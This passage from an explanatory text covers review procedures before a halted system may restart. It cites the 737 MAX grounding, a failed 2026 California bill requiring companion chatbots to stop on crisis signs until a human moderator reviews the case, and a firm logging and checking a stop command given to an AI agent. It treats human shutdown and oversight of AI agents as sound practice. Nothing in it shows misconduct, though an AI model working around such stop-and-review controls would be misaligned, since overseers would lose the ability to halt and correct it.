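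The review must also decide when the system may run again. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the order twenty months later, and each aircraft then needed specified corrections before its next flight. The order had no end date, so it could not expire and let unrepaired aircraft fly.

Under the PAUSE Act of 2026, a Californian bill that failed to become law, a companion chatbot would have had to stop generating conversation, without waiting for approval, if a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours. It could have resumed only after a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do.

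The bookkeeper's firm can use a much smaller review. When she stops the agent, the system can record who gave the command, when, and what the agent was doing. Someone else then checks whether the stop was warranted and whether the fault is fixed before allowing a restart. If an impostor gave the command, the record helps the firm find out how, and the agent can restart the same morning.
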